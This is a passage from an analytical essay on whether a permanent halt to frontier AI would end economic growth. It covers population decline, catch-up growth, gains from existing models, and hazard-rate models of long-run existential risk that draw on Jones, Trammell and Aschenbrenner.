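The population might also stop shrinking on its own if groups with large families keep multiplying, as they do in Alexander's projection to 2250. Jones mentions ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, who have had more than seven children per woman in recent decades. Suppose such groups are 1% of the world and grow by 2% a year while everyone else shrinks by 1%. The total population would fall for about 130 years, to roughly 40% of its starting size, and then begin to grow. This recovery would happen only if the children kept to their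 parents' way of life, and the new majority would advance the technological frontier only if enough of them became scientists. Jones agrees that the possibility matters but leaves it out of his model.

Governments could also make research more productive by speeding up clinical trials, admitting more foreign scientists or cutting paperwork. In the worked case, doubling what each researcher finds raises the eventual gain from 59% to 91%. That would be a large benefit, but the gain would still have a ceiling because the population keeps falling.

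The 59% forecast already includes progress from technologies other than AI, such as fusion power and better crops, so adding them would count them twice. A new technology could raise the ceiling only by increasing the supply of research. Medicine that kept scientists healthy and working for another thirty years would do this for a time. Genetic enhancement might do more, and reproductive technology could make it easier to have children later in life. All of these are speculative.

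Frontier AI would change that supply far more, because AI researchers don't depend on birth rates. Companies can run more copies as they build more chips, and each new generation of models can be better at research than the last. A permanent halt would stop that improvement. Existing models could keep making researchers more productive, perhaps enough to raise the ceiling substantially. But with β at 3, the contribution to growth from a fixed set of models on a fixed number of chips would fade, as it would for a fixed number of human researchers.

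### When growth would slow

Regulation can slow progress soonest, because a rule can delay a drug or a power station the year it takes effect. The growing difficulty of research is also already slowing progress, and would slow it much more within fifty years if the research workforce stopped growing. With a constant population and a constant share of people in research, growth of 1% a year would fall to 0.4% after fifty years and 0.25% after a hundred. More researchers from India, Africa and elsewhere could postpone most of that slowdown until the second half of this century or later.

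Population decline takes longer to affect growth. The world's population won't start to fall until about 2056 on the lower projection, or the 2080s on the UN's, and the effect on productivity is small for the first fifty years after that. But some of the countries that do the most research will shrink earlier. The UN expects China's population to fall from 1.4 billion to 633 million by 2100, or about 1% a year. Ageing will also strain pensions and public budgets well before it has much effect on the supply of ideas.

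A fifty-year halt would therefore probably slow growth at the frontier without ending it. The effect of population change appears over centuries. After three hundred years in the worked case, productivity in a world with a constant population would have risen by about 115% and would still be climbing. In a world whose population shrank by 1% a year, productivity would have risen by 57% and could rise little further, and the population would be a twentieth of its starting size.

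## How much progress catch-up growth and existing models would still bring

A slower technological frontier would matter most to people in rich countries, which are already near it. Most people live in poorer countries and could become several times richer by using methods that rich countries have had for decades. A halt to frontier AI would leave those methods available, along with existing AI models, which many firms have barely begun to use.

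### How far poorer countries could rise

In Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, poor countries grow faster than rich ones if both can use the same technology. They have fewer machines per worker, so each extra machine adds more to output. Copying is also cheaper than inventing, since a country that wants measles vaccine doesn't have to repeat the research.

Catch-up growth could still bring large gains. In 2024, income per person was $50,303 in high-income countries (World Bank figures in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for High Income Countries*), about 3.7 times the world average of $13,631 (FRED's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for World*). If income in rich countries stood still while the world average grew by 2% a year, the gap would close in ln(3.69)/ln(1.02), or about 66 years.

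But the world average includes the rich countries, which have about a sixth of the world's people. The average for everyone else is about $6,000, roughly an eighth of the rich-country level. At 2% annual growth, reaching that level would take about 105 years.

| Growth per year above that of rich countries | Years for the world average to catch up | Years for the average outside rich countries |
|---|---|---|
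| 0.5% | 262 | 417 |
| 1% | 131 | 209 |
| 2% | 66 | 105 |
| 4% | 33 | 53 |

These figures use market exchange rates, which overstate the gap in what people can buy, because rent, haircuts and other local services cost less in poor countries.

Catch-up growth offers most people far more than frontier growth does. In Jones's model, if the population shrinks by 1% a year, frontier productivity rises by 59% in total before it stops growing. The average person outside the rich countries could gain about 700% just by reaching today's rich-country income.

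### Whether they are catching up

The ratio between the richest and poorest countries' incomes grew fivefold from 1870 to 1990, according to figures cited in *Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021). The ratio of American to Indian income per person rose from 17 in 1950 to nearly 30 in 1990, then fell to nine in 2017, according to *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, 2021). India therefore gained on the United States by more than 4% a year after 1990. At that rate, it would close the rest of the gap in about fifty years.

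Both teams compared countries' starting incomes with their later growth and found that, on average, poorer countries began to grow faster than rich ones around the turn of the century. Kremer and colleagues found that the gap was widening by 0.5% a year between 1985 and 1995 and narrowing by 0.7% a year between 2005 and 2015. Patel and colleagues also found that incomes shrank in 42% of low-income countries in the 1980s, compared with 16% in the 2010s.

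The average pace was very slow, though. Patel and colleagues estimate that since 2000 a typical developing country has been closing its income gap with rich countries by about 0.4% a year, a pace that would take about 170 years to halve it. They measure the gap in logarithms, so a country that starts at an eighth of rich-country income would reach a little over a third of it after 170 years. It would at first grow only about 0.9 percentage points a year faster than rich countries. At the rate Kremer and colleagues found, halving the gap would take about a century.

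These averages count every country once, so China and India, which have more than a third of the world's people, are only two of the 124 data points. The typical person has caught up much faster than the typical country.

More recent evidence is discouraging. The World Bank (2026) expects that by 2028, developing economies other than China and India will have gone nearly a decade without narrowing their income gap with advanced economies. The pandemic and this year's energy crisis explain part of the stall, so it may not last. But developing-country governments' debts have also risen from under 40% of GDP in 2010 to over 70%, which leaves them less money to invest.

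Regional forecasts suggest that catch-up growth is leaving sub-Saharan Africa behind. The World Bank's *Highlights from Chapter 1* (2026) forecasts that India's economy will grow by about 7% in 2027 and sub-Saharan Africa's by 4.4%, compared with 1.9% in high-income countries. But the African region's population grows by about 2.4% a year, so its income per person would rise by only about 2%, hardly faster than in high-income countries.

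*(In)stability in the Dynamics of the Cross-Country Distribution of Income Per Capita* (Fiaschi and Johnson, 2025) also finds that the period of catch-up growth may be over. It projects how output per worker would be distributed across 102 countries if each period's pattern of change continued. The pattern from 1970 to 1995 leads to two clusters, one rich and one poor. The pattern of the 2000s leads to a single cluster, but there are some signs of a return to two after 2010. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that the convergence they found could be temporary.

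### Why the gap narrowed

The gap between rich and poor countries can also narrow because rich countries slow down. Fiaschi and Johnson think the narrowing of the 2000s owed more to the top fifth of countries slipping relative to the average than to the bottom three-fifths rising. Patel and colleagues disagree, finding that average growth fell by about half a percentage point in rich countries but rose by almost one point in low-income countries and 1.5 points in middle-income ones. *Convergence from Above* (Imam 2026) finds that countries richer than their long-run prospects would predict tend to grow more slowly afterwards, which narrows the gap without helping poorer countries.

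If a halt slowed growth in rich countries, measures of catch-up would improve even if poor countries grew no faster than before. That wouldn't be a benefit, except perhaps to people who value equality for its own sake.

Economists also disagree about what the evidence implies for the future. Acemoglu and Molina find in *Comment* that the result of Kremer and colleagues disappears once they allow for permanent differences between countries. Kremer and colleagues reply that doing so removes exactly the differences that matter. Kremer and colleagues are right when the aim is to predict whether Malawi will ever be as rich as Denmark, because that question is about the actual gap in incomes. But a simple comparison of incomes and growth doesn't explain why the gap narrowed or show whether it will keep narrowing, as Acemoglu and Molina correctly point out.

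*The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (Pesaran and Smith, 2026) uses data on 157 countries from 1950 to 2019. It finds that after a shock, a country returns to its own long-run output path in about six years on average, but that different countries' paths hardly converge. The level of a country's path depends partly on how well the law protects property and how prone the country is to conflict.

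If that is right, access to technology isn't enough, and poor countries catch up only when something raises their income path. That has happened before. Kremer and colleagues looked at 18 features of policy, government and the economy that went with higher income in 1985, such as schooling and investment, and found that 15 had since moved, on average, towards rich-country levels.

So 2% a year is an optimistic assumption for the whole poorer world, although India has managed twice that for a generation. Even the slow pace that Patel and colleagues found would, over fifty years, raise income by about 49% in a country that starts at an eighth of the rich level. If the frontier also rose by 30%, as it does in Jones's model with a shrinking population, and poor countries adopted the new methods too, income there would nearly double, and people in such a country would not call that stagnation.

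Catch-up growth is a limited remedy for stagnation because it doesn't itself advance the technological frontier. Once a country has adopted the best methods in use, it grows only as fast as the frontier does. People in richer countries also have fewer children, so faster catch-up would probably make world population decline sooner. But catch-up would give poor countries the means to train more scientists, which would help advance the frontier for a few decades.

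### What could improve if training stopped

The progress that existing models could still bring is harder to measure. Charlie_Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, asks how much growth people would lose each year if developers stopped training frontier models but kept improving everything around them. He gives no estimate, but his list of what could still change is a good start toward one.

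Companies could adapt a model to a particular job by training it a little further on their own data. He imagines letting each team use about a hundredth of the model's original training computation per year, which would be 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that took 10²⁶ to train. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement caps further training of a finished model at 10²³ FLOP, so adaptation could continue but on a smaller scale.

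They could also improve the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory and controls when it runs again. The same model can do much more with a good harness, which might, for example, break a long job into steps and have a second copy check each one.

Running the models would get cheaper as engineers found more ways to reuse earlier calculations and reduce the time chips sit idle. New chips would help more. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. Epoch expects growth to slow, but if a halt didn't restrict chipmakers, people could still run many more copies of the same models every year.

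Firms could also reorganise their work around existing models. An insurer that gives its clerks a chatbot saves some typing, but one that redesigns how it handles claims might settle most of them within minutes. Engineers could also put existing models into robots, which would extend the models' use from office work to cooking, building and nursing.

### Whether growth could exceed 5% a year

Matthew Barnett thinks the progress from catch-up growth and existing models would fall far short of what people would lose under a halt. He argues that AI able to substitute for human labour would raise growth rates at least tenfold, according to simple growth models, and would then produce nearly all progress. He compares pausing AI now with pausing electricity in 1880. Most other technologies came to depend on electricity.

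A commenter replied that even if AI stopped improving at its 2027 level, growth would rise comfortably above 5% a year as people adapted it to new uses such as robotics. He thought current models were intelligent enough to do a fair amount of manual work, and that the remaining problems were fairly ordinary, such as choosing which robots to mass-produce and training them for particular jobs. Even with a pause by 2027, he expected robots to replace at least 10% of manual labour by 2030.

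Barnett was very sceptical that robots would replace 10% of manual labour by 2030, with or without a pause, though he said he might accept a weaker version of the claim. He also pointed out that most proposals for a pause would limit the supply of AI chips. Engineers need those chips to train robots, partly because much of the training data comes from computer simulations.

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) estimates that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than about 0.7% over a decade. It multiplies the share of work that AI would profitably take over in that time, a little under 5%, by the average saving on that work, about 15%.

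His inputs came from studies of much weaker models, so his estimate is now too low for existing models, but the method is still useful. If existing models could halve the cost of half of all work, total costs would fall by a quarter, and the same workers and machines could produce a third more. Spread over ten years, that would add about 2.9 percentage points to annual growth. The World Bank expects the American economy to grow by about 2.2% this year, so growth would be just above 5%.

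That is a very demanding assumption, and the extra growth would end after ten years, once firms had made the savings. A fixed set of models can raise income, perhaps by a lot, but can't keep raising it this way.

If robots running existing models could do every job involved in making more robots, from mining to repairs, output could keep growing through investment alone, without new ideas or more people. In the simplest model of this kind, the growth rate equals the share of output invested times the yearly output per dollar of machinery, minus the share of machinery that wears out each year. If people invest 25% of output, each dollar of machinery produces 33 cents a year, and 5% of machinery wears out each year, growth is 0.25 × 0.33 − 0.05, or a little over 3% a year. Reaching 5% would require investing about 30% of output.

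But if even a small part of the work still needs people, that part eventually holds back the rest. Barnett and the commenter disagree mainly about whether models at about today's level can substitute for labour thoroughly enough to avoid this. If they can, a halt that kept these models would not prevent the acceleration Barnett expects, but if they fall just short, it would prevent nearly all of it.

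### What the evidence shows so far

Existing models have not yet changed productivity figures much. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), American output per hour rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. It has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, which is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but almost exactly the average since 1947. AI may explain some of the improvement, but many other things changed after 2019.

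Productivity growth has been weaker in American manufacturing, where output per hour has grown by only 0.3% a year since late 2019 and fell slightly over the past year. There is no sign yet in these figures that robots are about to replace a tenth of manual labour.

These figures may mean that existing models can add little, or that firms have hardly begun to use them well. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), supports the second reading. It calls AI transformative but argues that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. If so, a halt would reduce growth only slightly for some years, because firms would still be learning how to use the models they had.

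Electricity also took a long time to raise factory productivity, as the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Twenty years later they supplied more than half, and the largest productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories so that each machine could have its own motor.

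This history weakens Barnett's comparison. A pause in 1880 would have come before there were any proper power stations, when people had almost nothing to keep. Halting AI now while keeping its models is more like freezing the design of electrical equipment in about 1900 and letting people go on wiring factories and homes. That would have brought decades of growth, but people would have missed radio, computers and most of the other inventions that later grew out of electrical engineering, so Barnett is still right about the long run.

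Breast cancer screening is a clearer example of a gain that doesn't depend on frontier AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used an AI system detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. In earlier results from the trial, AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

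The system only reads mammograms, so a halt to general-purpose models would not have prevented it. The trial began in 2021, and the full results took until 2026. Hospitals in most countries have yet to act on them. Medicine could improve for many years just by testing and adopting tools like this.

Poor countries have the most to gain from cheap expertise but are the least prepared to use it. World Bank economists warn that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries, according to Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026). Many developing countries lack computing infrastructure, technical expertise and data in local languages, and the 24 poorest economies have less than 0.1% of the world's data-centre capacity. People can use a model that runs abroad, so the lack of data centres matters less than the lack of electricity, internet access and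 trained staff. A halt wouldn't fix those problems, but it would give these countries time to fix them while the best existing models became cheaper to run.

### Whether frozen models could do enough research

Growth from savings and adoption eventually runs out, so growth in the very long run still depends on new ideas. Existing models might supply those too. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, tested this by giving groups of ordinary coding agents a topic or a whole field, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to make useful progress, but no scientific ideas.

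Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, and a computer has verified several of the proofs. Some of the results came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been on public sale for almost two months. A halt that kept existing models would therefore preserve at least this much research ability.

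The experiment also revealed two obstacles. In a sixth area, the agents proposed laboratory experiments that nobody has carried out. The agents also worked faster than people could check them, so Gusev and Bernal Neira expect a full review to take months. They cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking the output. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that is easy to verify and on open-ended work.

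These obstacles matter a great deal in Jones's model. If every discovery still needs a person to check it or run the experiment, AI multiplies each researcher's output, but total research still shrinks with the population. If agents can do research unaided, they can replace the researchers lost to population decline.

With R(t) for the amount of research in year t and R₀ for today's amount, the formula from the previous section becomes

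(A/A₀)³ = 1 + 0.03 · ∫ R(t)/R₀ dt

when productivity grows by 1% a year today and β is 3. The table uses this formula and assumes that the population falls by 1% a year.

| What existing models contribute | Rise in productivity after 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years | Eventual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 43% | 53% | 59% |
| They double what each researcher finds | 50% | 69% | 84% | 91% |
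| They do as much research as today's scientists, on a fixed number of chips | 54% | 81% | 112% | no limit |
| The same, but with 3% more computing power each year | 78% | 180% | 640% | no limit |

If models only help human researchers, progress would still end as the researchers disappeared, even if the models made them much more productive. Making each researcher ten times as productive would raise the eventual gain to about 214%. If agents work unaided on a fixed number of chips, progress never quite ends, but it becomes very slow.

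In the last row, frozen models fully make up for the missing people, and productivity keeps growing by at least 1% a year however few human scientists are left. Computing power for AI is now growing far faster than 3% a year. Growth of 3% a year would increase it 400-fold over two centuries, which would take a lot of electricity but doesn't look impossible.

That row is too generous in assuming that enough copies of a model can solve any problem. Copies of one model tend to share blind spots, and a problem beyond the model's ability may stay unsolved however many copies work on it. Better harnesses and new experimental data would help, but nobody knows how much. The row also assumes that robots or people can run as many experiments as the agents propose.

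On present evidence, the second row is the best guess for laboratory science and medicine, where people still have to do the experiments. Mathematics and other theoretical fields may already be closer to the third or fourth row, because computers can check proofs. Most of what raises living standards comes from work that somebody has to test in the physical world. Unless robots can run those tests, frozen models would probably delay the end of growth rather than prevent it.

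### If the halt also caps chips or withdraws existing models

A halt that capped the number of AI chips would rule out the fourth row and leave at best the third. It would also make robots more expensive to train, as Barnett says, and slow the spread of AI to poor countries, because more people would be competing for the same computing power. Engineers could still make models cheaper to run on existing chips, though these savings must eventually run out. If governments stopped chip production altogether, the supply of computing power would shrink as old chips failed.

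Yet supporters of a halt have good reasons to want a cap on chip numbers. Plentiful chips make secret training runs easier, and agents that can do general research can also look for ways to train a dangerous AI with less computing power. The halt that best protects growth is therefore harder to enforce. A compromise would be to let chip numbers grow only in data centres that inspectors can monitor.

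The loss would be much greater if existing models were withdrawn. The first row of the table would apply again, most of the adaptation and reorganisation that firms have begun would end, and people would lose tools they already use at work. The Sanders and Casar bill might lead to the withdrawal of some of the strongest models. Specialised systems such as the Swedish one would probably survive if the law named general-purpose AI, but a vaguer law could cover them too.

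Any of these halts would cause some short-term economic damage. The World Bank lists AI investment among the few things supporting growth in 2026, and much of that money pays for data centres that companies would no longer want if they couldn't train new models. Capping chips or withdrawing models would deepen the slump. It might last several years, but slumps of this kind end, and the data centres and power stations would remain.

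Catch-up growth would continue under even the strictest of these halts. Clean water, reliable electricity, good schools and honest courts made countries rich long before language models existed, and billions of people still lack at least one of them.

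## Whether a world that stands still accumulates risk

A world that halted frontier AI could keep growing for decades and still destroy itself, because it would still have nuclear weapons and biology labs. If the hazard rate stays constant at h per year, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−hT), which falls towards zero as T grows, however small h is.

The size of h determines how long that takes. The chance of survival drops to one half after (ln 2)/h years, or about 0.69/h.

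| Hazard rate | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | Even odds of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year | 61% | 0.7% | almost none | 139 years |
| 0.1% a year | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 690 years |
| 1% a century | 99% | 90% | 37% | 6,900 years |

Alexander's guesses fit the first row. A civilization in the last row has a 99% chance of surviving the next century, so its people could reasonably call it safe, but it will probably not last 10,000 years. Someone thinking about their grandchildren could therefore agree with a longtermist on h but disagree about whether it matters.

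Eventual disaster is certain in these cases only because h never falls. Suppose h starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century. The risk over all future years then adds up to 0.001 × 100/ln 2, or about 0.144, and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−0.144), or 87%. But if h falls only in proportion to 1/t, the total grows without limit and disaster is still certain eventually. The danger of a permanent halt therefore depends on how h would change afterwards.

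### Why faster progress might be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that stagnation is safe only if no dangerous technology exists yet. Trammell is an economist at Stanford, and Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI employee who now runs an investment firm. The paper grew out of Aschenbrenner's draft *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, which he shared on the EA Forum as leopold (2019) and turned into a working paper in 2020.

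Their argument depends on the difference between background risk and transition risk. Background risk, which they call state risk, accumulates as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. Nuclear arsenals are one source of it. Transition risk comes once, from developing something new, such as an AI whose effects nobody can predict.

In the previous year's version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) start with background risk alone. Let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the hazard rate at that level. The total risk over all time is

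X = ∫ δ(A)/(dA/dt) dA

and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−X). (They leave out natural disasters, citing an estimate that these threaten humanity with less than a one in 870,000 chance of extinction per year.) Dividing by dA/dt, the speed of progress, accounts for how long the world spends at each level. If a dangerous stretch of technology has a hazard rate of 0.1% a year and takes 50 years to cross, it adds 0.05 to X. At twice the speed it adds 0.025. A world that stops partway never gets across, so X grows without limit.

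Faster progress can raise the danger in the short run if the next level of technology is more dangerous than the current one. But people have to pass through that level anyway to reach any safer ones, so reaching it sooner doesn't add to the total risk. If there are no safer levels, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if such shocks kept happening, one of those standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

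This gives no reason to expect that safer levels exist. Their reason is that rich societies pay more for safety. As people get richer, another holiday or a bigger car adds less to their lives, while the lives they stand to lose become more valuable to them. At first people accept new dangers in exchange for growth, but later they give up a rising share of their income to reduce those dangers. The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls, as air pollution has in many industrialising countries. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve.

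In the 2024 version the hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

Here δ̄ is a constant and x is the share of possible income that people consume. They give up the rest for safety, by paying for things like pandemic detection or by going without products they have banned. The exponent α measures how quickly technology adds danger, and β measures how well sacrifice removes it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, so people would become safer if they held their consumption steady and spent all later growth on safety. Long-run survival also requires γ to be above 1, where γ measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption fades. They use 1.5, a central estimate in macroeconomics.

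They illustrate this with a simulation in which technology grows by 2% a year. The hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today, peaks at just under 0.2% in about 25 years, and then slowly declines. The chance of surviving forever is about 65%, and moving technology ten years ahead today would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points.

If growth stopped today in the same simulation, the hazard rate would stay at its present level. The equations then give these chances of survival:

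| Years from now | If growth continues | If growth stops today |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86% | 90% |
| 300 | 74% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 34% |
| Forever | 65% | 0% |

The world that stops is safer for roughly the first 270 years because it avoids the peak in risk. The simulation is an illustration and its dates aren't forecasts, but the order of events would be the same wherever the worst danger still lies ahead. A commenter in *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, an EA Forum discussion, made the similar point that stagnation might be better than continuing towards the peak if the risk is low now and the peak would be very high.

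In the comments on Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2019 post, Benjamin Todd asked whether people should care about the expected number of future lives rather than the chance of surviving indefinitely. Aschenbrenner replied that futures in which humanity lasts a very long time are far more valuable than any in which catastrophe is inevitable, though he wanted to think more about futures that are long but finite. The question matters a great deal for a halt, because in this simulation stopping growth is better for someone who cares mainly about the next two centuries but worse for someone who cares about the next million years.

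### When stopping is safest

The result changes for transition risk, the danger that comes from developing new technology. If each new technology carries a fixed chance of disaster, speed makes no difference to the total risk as long as people eventually develop them all. Developing several at once might be more or less dangerous than developing them one at a time. But stopping avoids the risk from every technology not yet developed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that when transition risk is the only danger, complete stagnation is the safest course.

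The real world has both state risk, which comes from staying at a given level of technology, and transition risk, which comes from moving to a new one. The December 2025 version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), says that transition risk can limit the growth rate that minimises total risk, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive". With zero growth, even a tiny background risk lasts forever and makes catastrophe certain, so any growth path with some chance of lasting survival is better.

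The word "any" makes this result sound more alarming than it is. A background risk of one in a million a year would be enough to produce it, yet a stagnant world facing that risk would have even odds of surviving for nearly 700,000 years. The result shows that permanent stagnation eventually fails if background risk never goes away, but not whether that takes a century or a million years.

It also requires that a growing society have some chance of surviving forever. If that chance is zero, faster growth can't lower it but can bring the end closer. The 2024 paper includes such a case, where γ is below 1. In that case, a society that stagnates at a low level of technology may last a very long time, while one that grows quickly reaches a permanently higher hazard rate.

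### Whether the result applies to a halt on frontier AI

Trammell and Aschenbrenner study technological progress as a whole, while a halt stops one technology that may carry an unusually large transition risk. They acknowledge this limit, writing that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies that help people engineer pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all research. They also say that the paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since growth in their model helps partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

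In their own example, risk depends heavily on the balance between technologies. Suppose the hazard rate is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of other technology at time t and the denominator stands for policies and safety tools that improve at their own pace, whatever happens to A. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, total risk is 2 and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−2), or 14%. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, total risk is infinite and the chance of surviving forever is zero. If A stays at 1, total risk is 1 and the chance rises to 37%. Stopping is the safest choice here because safety keeps improving while other technology stands still. Supporters of a halt hope for something like this with AI, where alignment work would continue while capabilities stood still.

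Some writers apply the general result directly to AI anyway. Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, a newsletter article about the 2024 paper, argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty means less time exposed to the danger. It concludes that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". This assumes that AI's danger is a background risk. If the danger comes from the steps themselves, people face all ten at either speed. If researchers also need time after each step to learn how to control what they have built, the five-year schedule is more dangerous. The article also mentions a more cautious paper by Jones, who finds that even infinite wealth might not justify a risk of extinction, although much longer lives might.

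A halt to AI could still leave the world stuck with its background risk if it ended growth everywhere else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate how slow growth can become before lasting survival is impossible. If technology grows as a power of time, t^k, survival requires

k > (β + γ − 1)/((β − α)(γ − 1))

which is 5 with the numbers in their simulation. (Raising γ to 3 would lower it to 2.) In Jones's growth model with a constant population and no help from AI, productivity eventually grows only as t^(1/3), which is far too slow, and with a shrinking population it stops altogether. If existing models could do research unaided on a growing number of chips, growth would stay exponential and easily pass this test.

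If both models are right, the long-run danger of a halt depends on whether the AI systems it freezes can replace human researchers. But both models describe what happens over many centuries, and if those systems can't replace researchers, the world could still last a long time.

### Whether people would buy enough safety

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass as societies get richer. According to a *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he considers Aschenbrenner's 2020 model the best argument that it will. He objects that risk in the model comes from consumption, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. Without the link to consumption, the model gives no strong reason to expect those risks to fall.

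Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since made the hazard rate depend directly on technology, and believe the new model withstands his criticism. It does meet the objection as he put it, but the hazard rate falls only if giving up consumption removes danger faster than technology adds it (β larger than α). They defend this assumption by pointing out that if it is false, people can't avoid catastrophe without giving up nearly all consumption, so the speed of progress makes no difference. That is a sensible reason to concentrate on the hopeful case, but it isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

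Carl Shulman, quoted in a comment on leopold's post, raises the more damaging objection that the model treats safety policy as a single decision by the whole world. He calls this "assuming away approximately all of the problem". A world that decided together would have no nuclear arsenals, and after SARS it would have prepared well enough to stop Covid. Countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and getting richer doesn't remove that fear. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that bad enough policy could overturn their result.

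Shulman's objection weakens the case that growth brings safety, but it does not show that stagnation is safe, since poorer countries also fear their neighbours. It may, however, give some reason for hope about a halted world. Governments that had used inspections to enforce a worldwide ban on frontier AI would have cooperated far more than they do now, and they might be able to use some of the same methods to control dangerous biology.

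In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh argues that the effect of growth on survival depends on the kind of growth. He divides technology into dangerous capability and defensive capacity. Firms and governments invest heavily in capability because they keep the profits or the strategic advantage. They invest too little in defence because much of the benefit goes to rivals and to people not yet born. A permanent halt would stop AI developers from adding to dangerous capability, but biotechnology would continue to advance with the same bias toward capability over defence, so the hazard rate could still rise.

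No formula with fixed exponents can capture all of this. Ben Snodin argues in an EA Forum review of the 2020 paper, which *Book Review* draws on, that the real path of the hazard rate will depend on details such as the order in which technologies arrive, how dangerous they are and how stable institutions are. A commenter on *Book Review* rejects the whole approach, arguing that existential risks are specific, unprecedented events that shouldn't be treated as one smooth quantity.

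A hazard rate can still summarise what somebody believes about many specific events, but calculations that use one should account for its uncertainty. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 0.01% or 0.19% a year. Using the average rate, 0.1%, gives a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years. The correct answer is about 53%, the average of a 90% chance at the low rate and a 15% chance at the high rate. Over 10,000 years, the chance is about 18% instead of 0.005%. Putting a best guess for h into e^(−hT) therefore exaggerates the long-run danger of standing still.

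### Whether the danger would fall after a halt

Issa Rice, commenting as riceissa on leopold's 2019 post, expected the hazard rate to drop close to zero if growth stopped for a thousand years, because nobody would be inventing dangerous new technologies. He started from Ord's estimate that human activity has about a 19% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. He then removed the risk from AI and unforeseen dangers, reduced the risk from engineered pandemics by an uncertain amount, and got a remaining risk of between 0.3% and 4% for the century.

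Another commenter, Alex HT, answered that even a 1% risk per century eventually leads to extinction if it continues. He suspected that people who expect the danger to disappear are imagining a world that stops growing but keeps working on safety. Rice agreed that he shouldn't have said "near zero".

Trammell argued that the drop would be smaller. Most of Ord's figure comes from technologies Ord expects later this century. If the current hazard rate is 1% a century, Trammell guessed, most of it comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate. Stopping research would then lower the rate from 1% to perhaps 0.8%, not from 20% to 1%. Trammell meant these numbers only as an illustration.

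Trammell's comparison is right for the day research stops, but Rice's is more useful for deciding whether to stop it. Without a halt, the hazard rate would later rise as the dangers in Ord's forecast arrived. A halt would prevent that rise, in addition to causing any immediate drop in the rate. At a constant hazard rate of 0.3% a century, the world has even odds of surviving about 23,000 years, and at a constant 4%, about 1,700.

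Rice, however, was imagining an end to all growth. A halt on AI alone would let biotechnology advance, and engineered pandemics account for nearly all of the difference between his lower and upper figures. The upper figure is therefore the better guide, and it could be too low if stronger AI would have helped defend against pandemics.

People could also reduce the danger during a halt by using existing technology to dismantle warheads, monitor sewage for new diseases and screen orders for synthetic DNA. If such efforts halved a 0.1% annual hazard rate every century, a halted world would have the 87% chance of surviving forever calculated above. Launching an AI with a 20% chance of destroying the world leaves at most an 80% chance, even if the AI removes every other danger. If the same efforts had no lasting effect, the halted world would eventually be destroyed, and launching the AI would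 offer a better chance of long-run survival.

*Book Review* illustrates the trade-off with a hypothetical 0.2% annual risk of nuclear war, which faster growth would raise to 0.8% for a while before lowering it to 0.05%. Each year at the higher rate adds 0.6 percentage points of risk and each later year removes 0.15, so it takes 40 safer years to offset a decade of extra danger. The review notes that this reasoning suits lasting dangers like nuclear weapons better than sudden ones like AI, where a disaster during the dangerous period would leave no safer years.

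### Dangers already in the world

A halt would not undo what people have already built. In *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, David Manheim, who studies large-scale risks, draws on the writer Lewis Anslow to criticise the assumption that society will stay the same if technology does. His example is nuclear power, where opposition to new reactors led utilities to burn more coal as demand for electricity grew.

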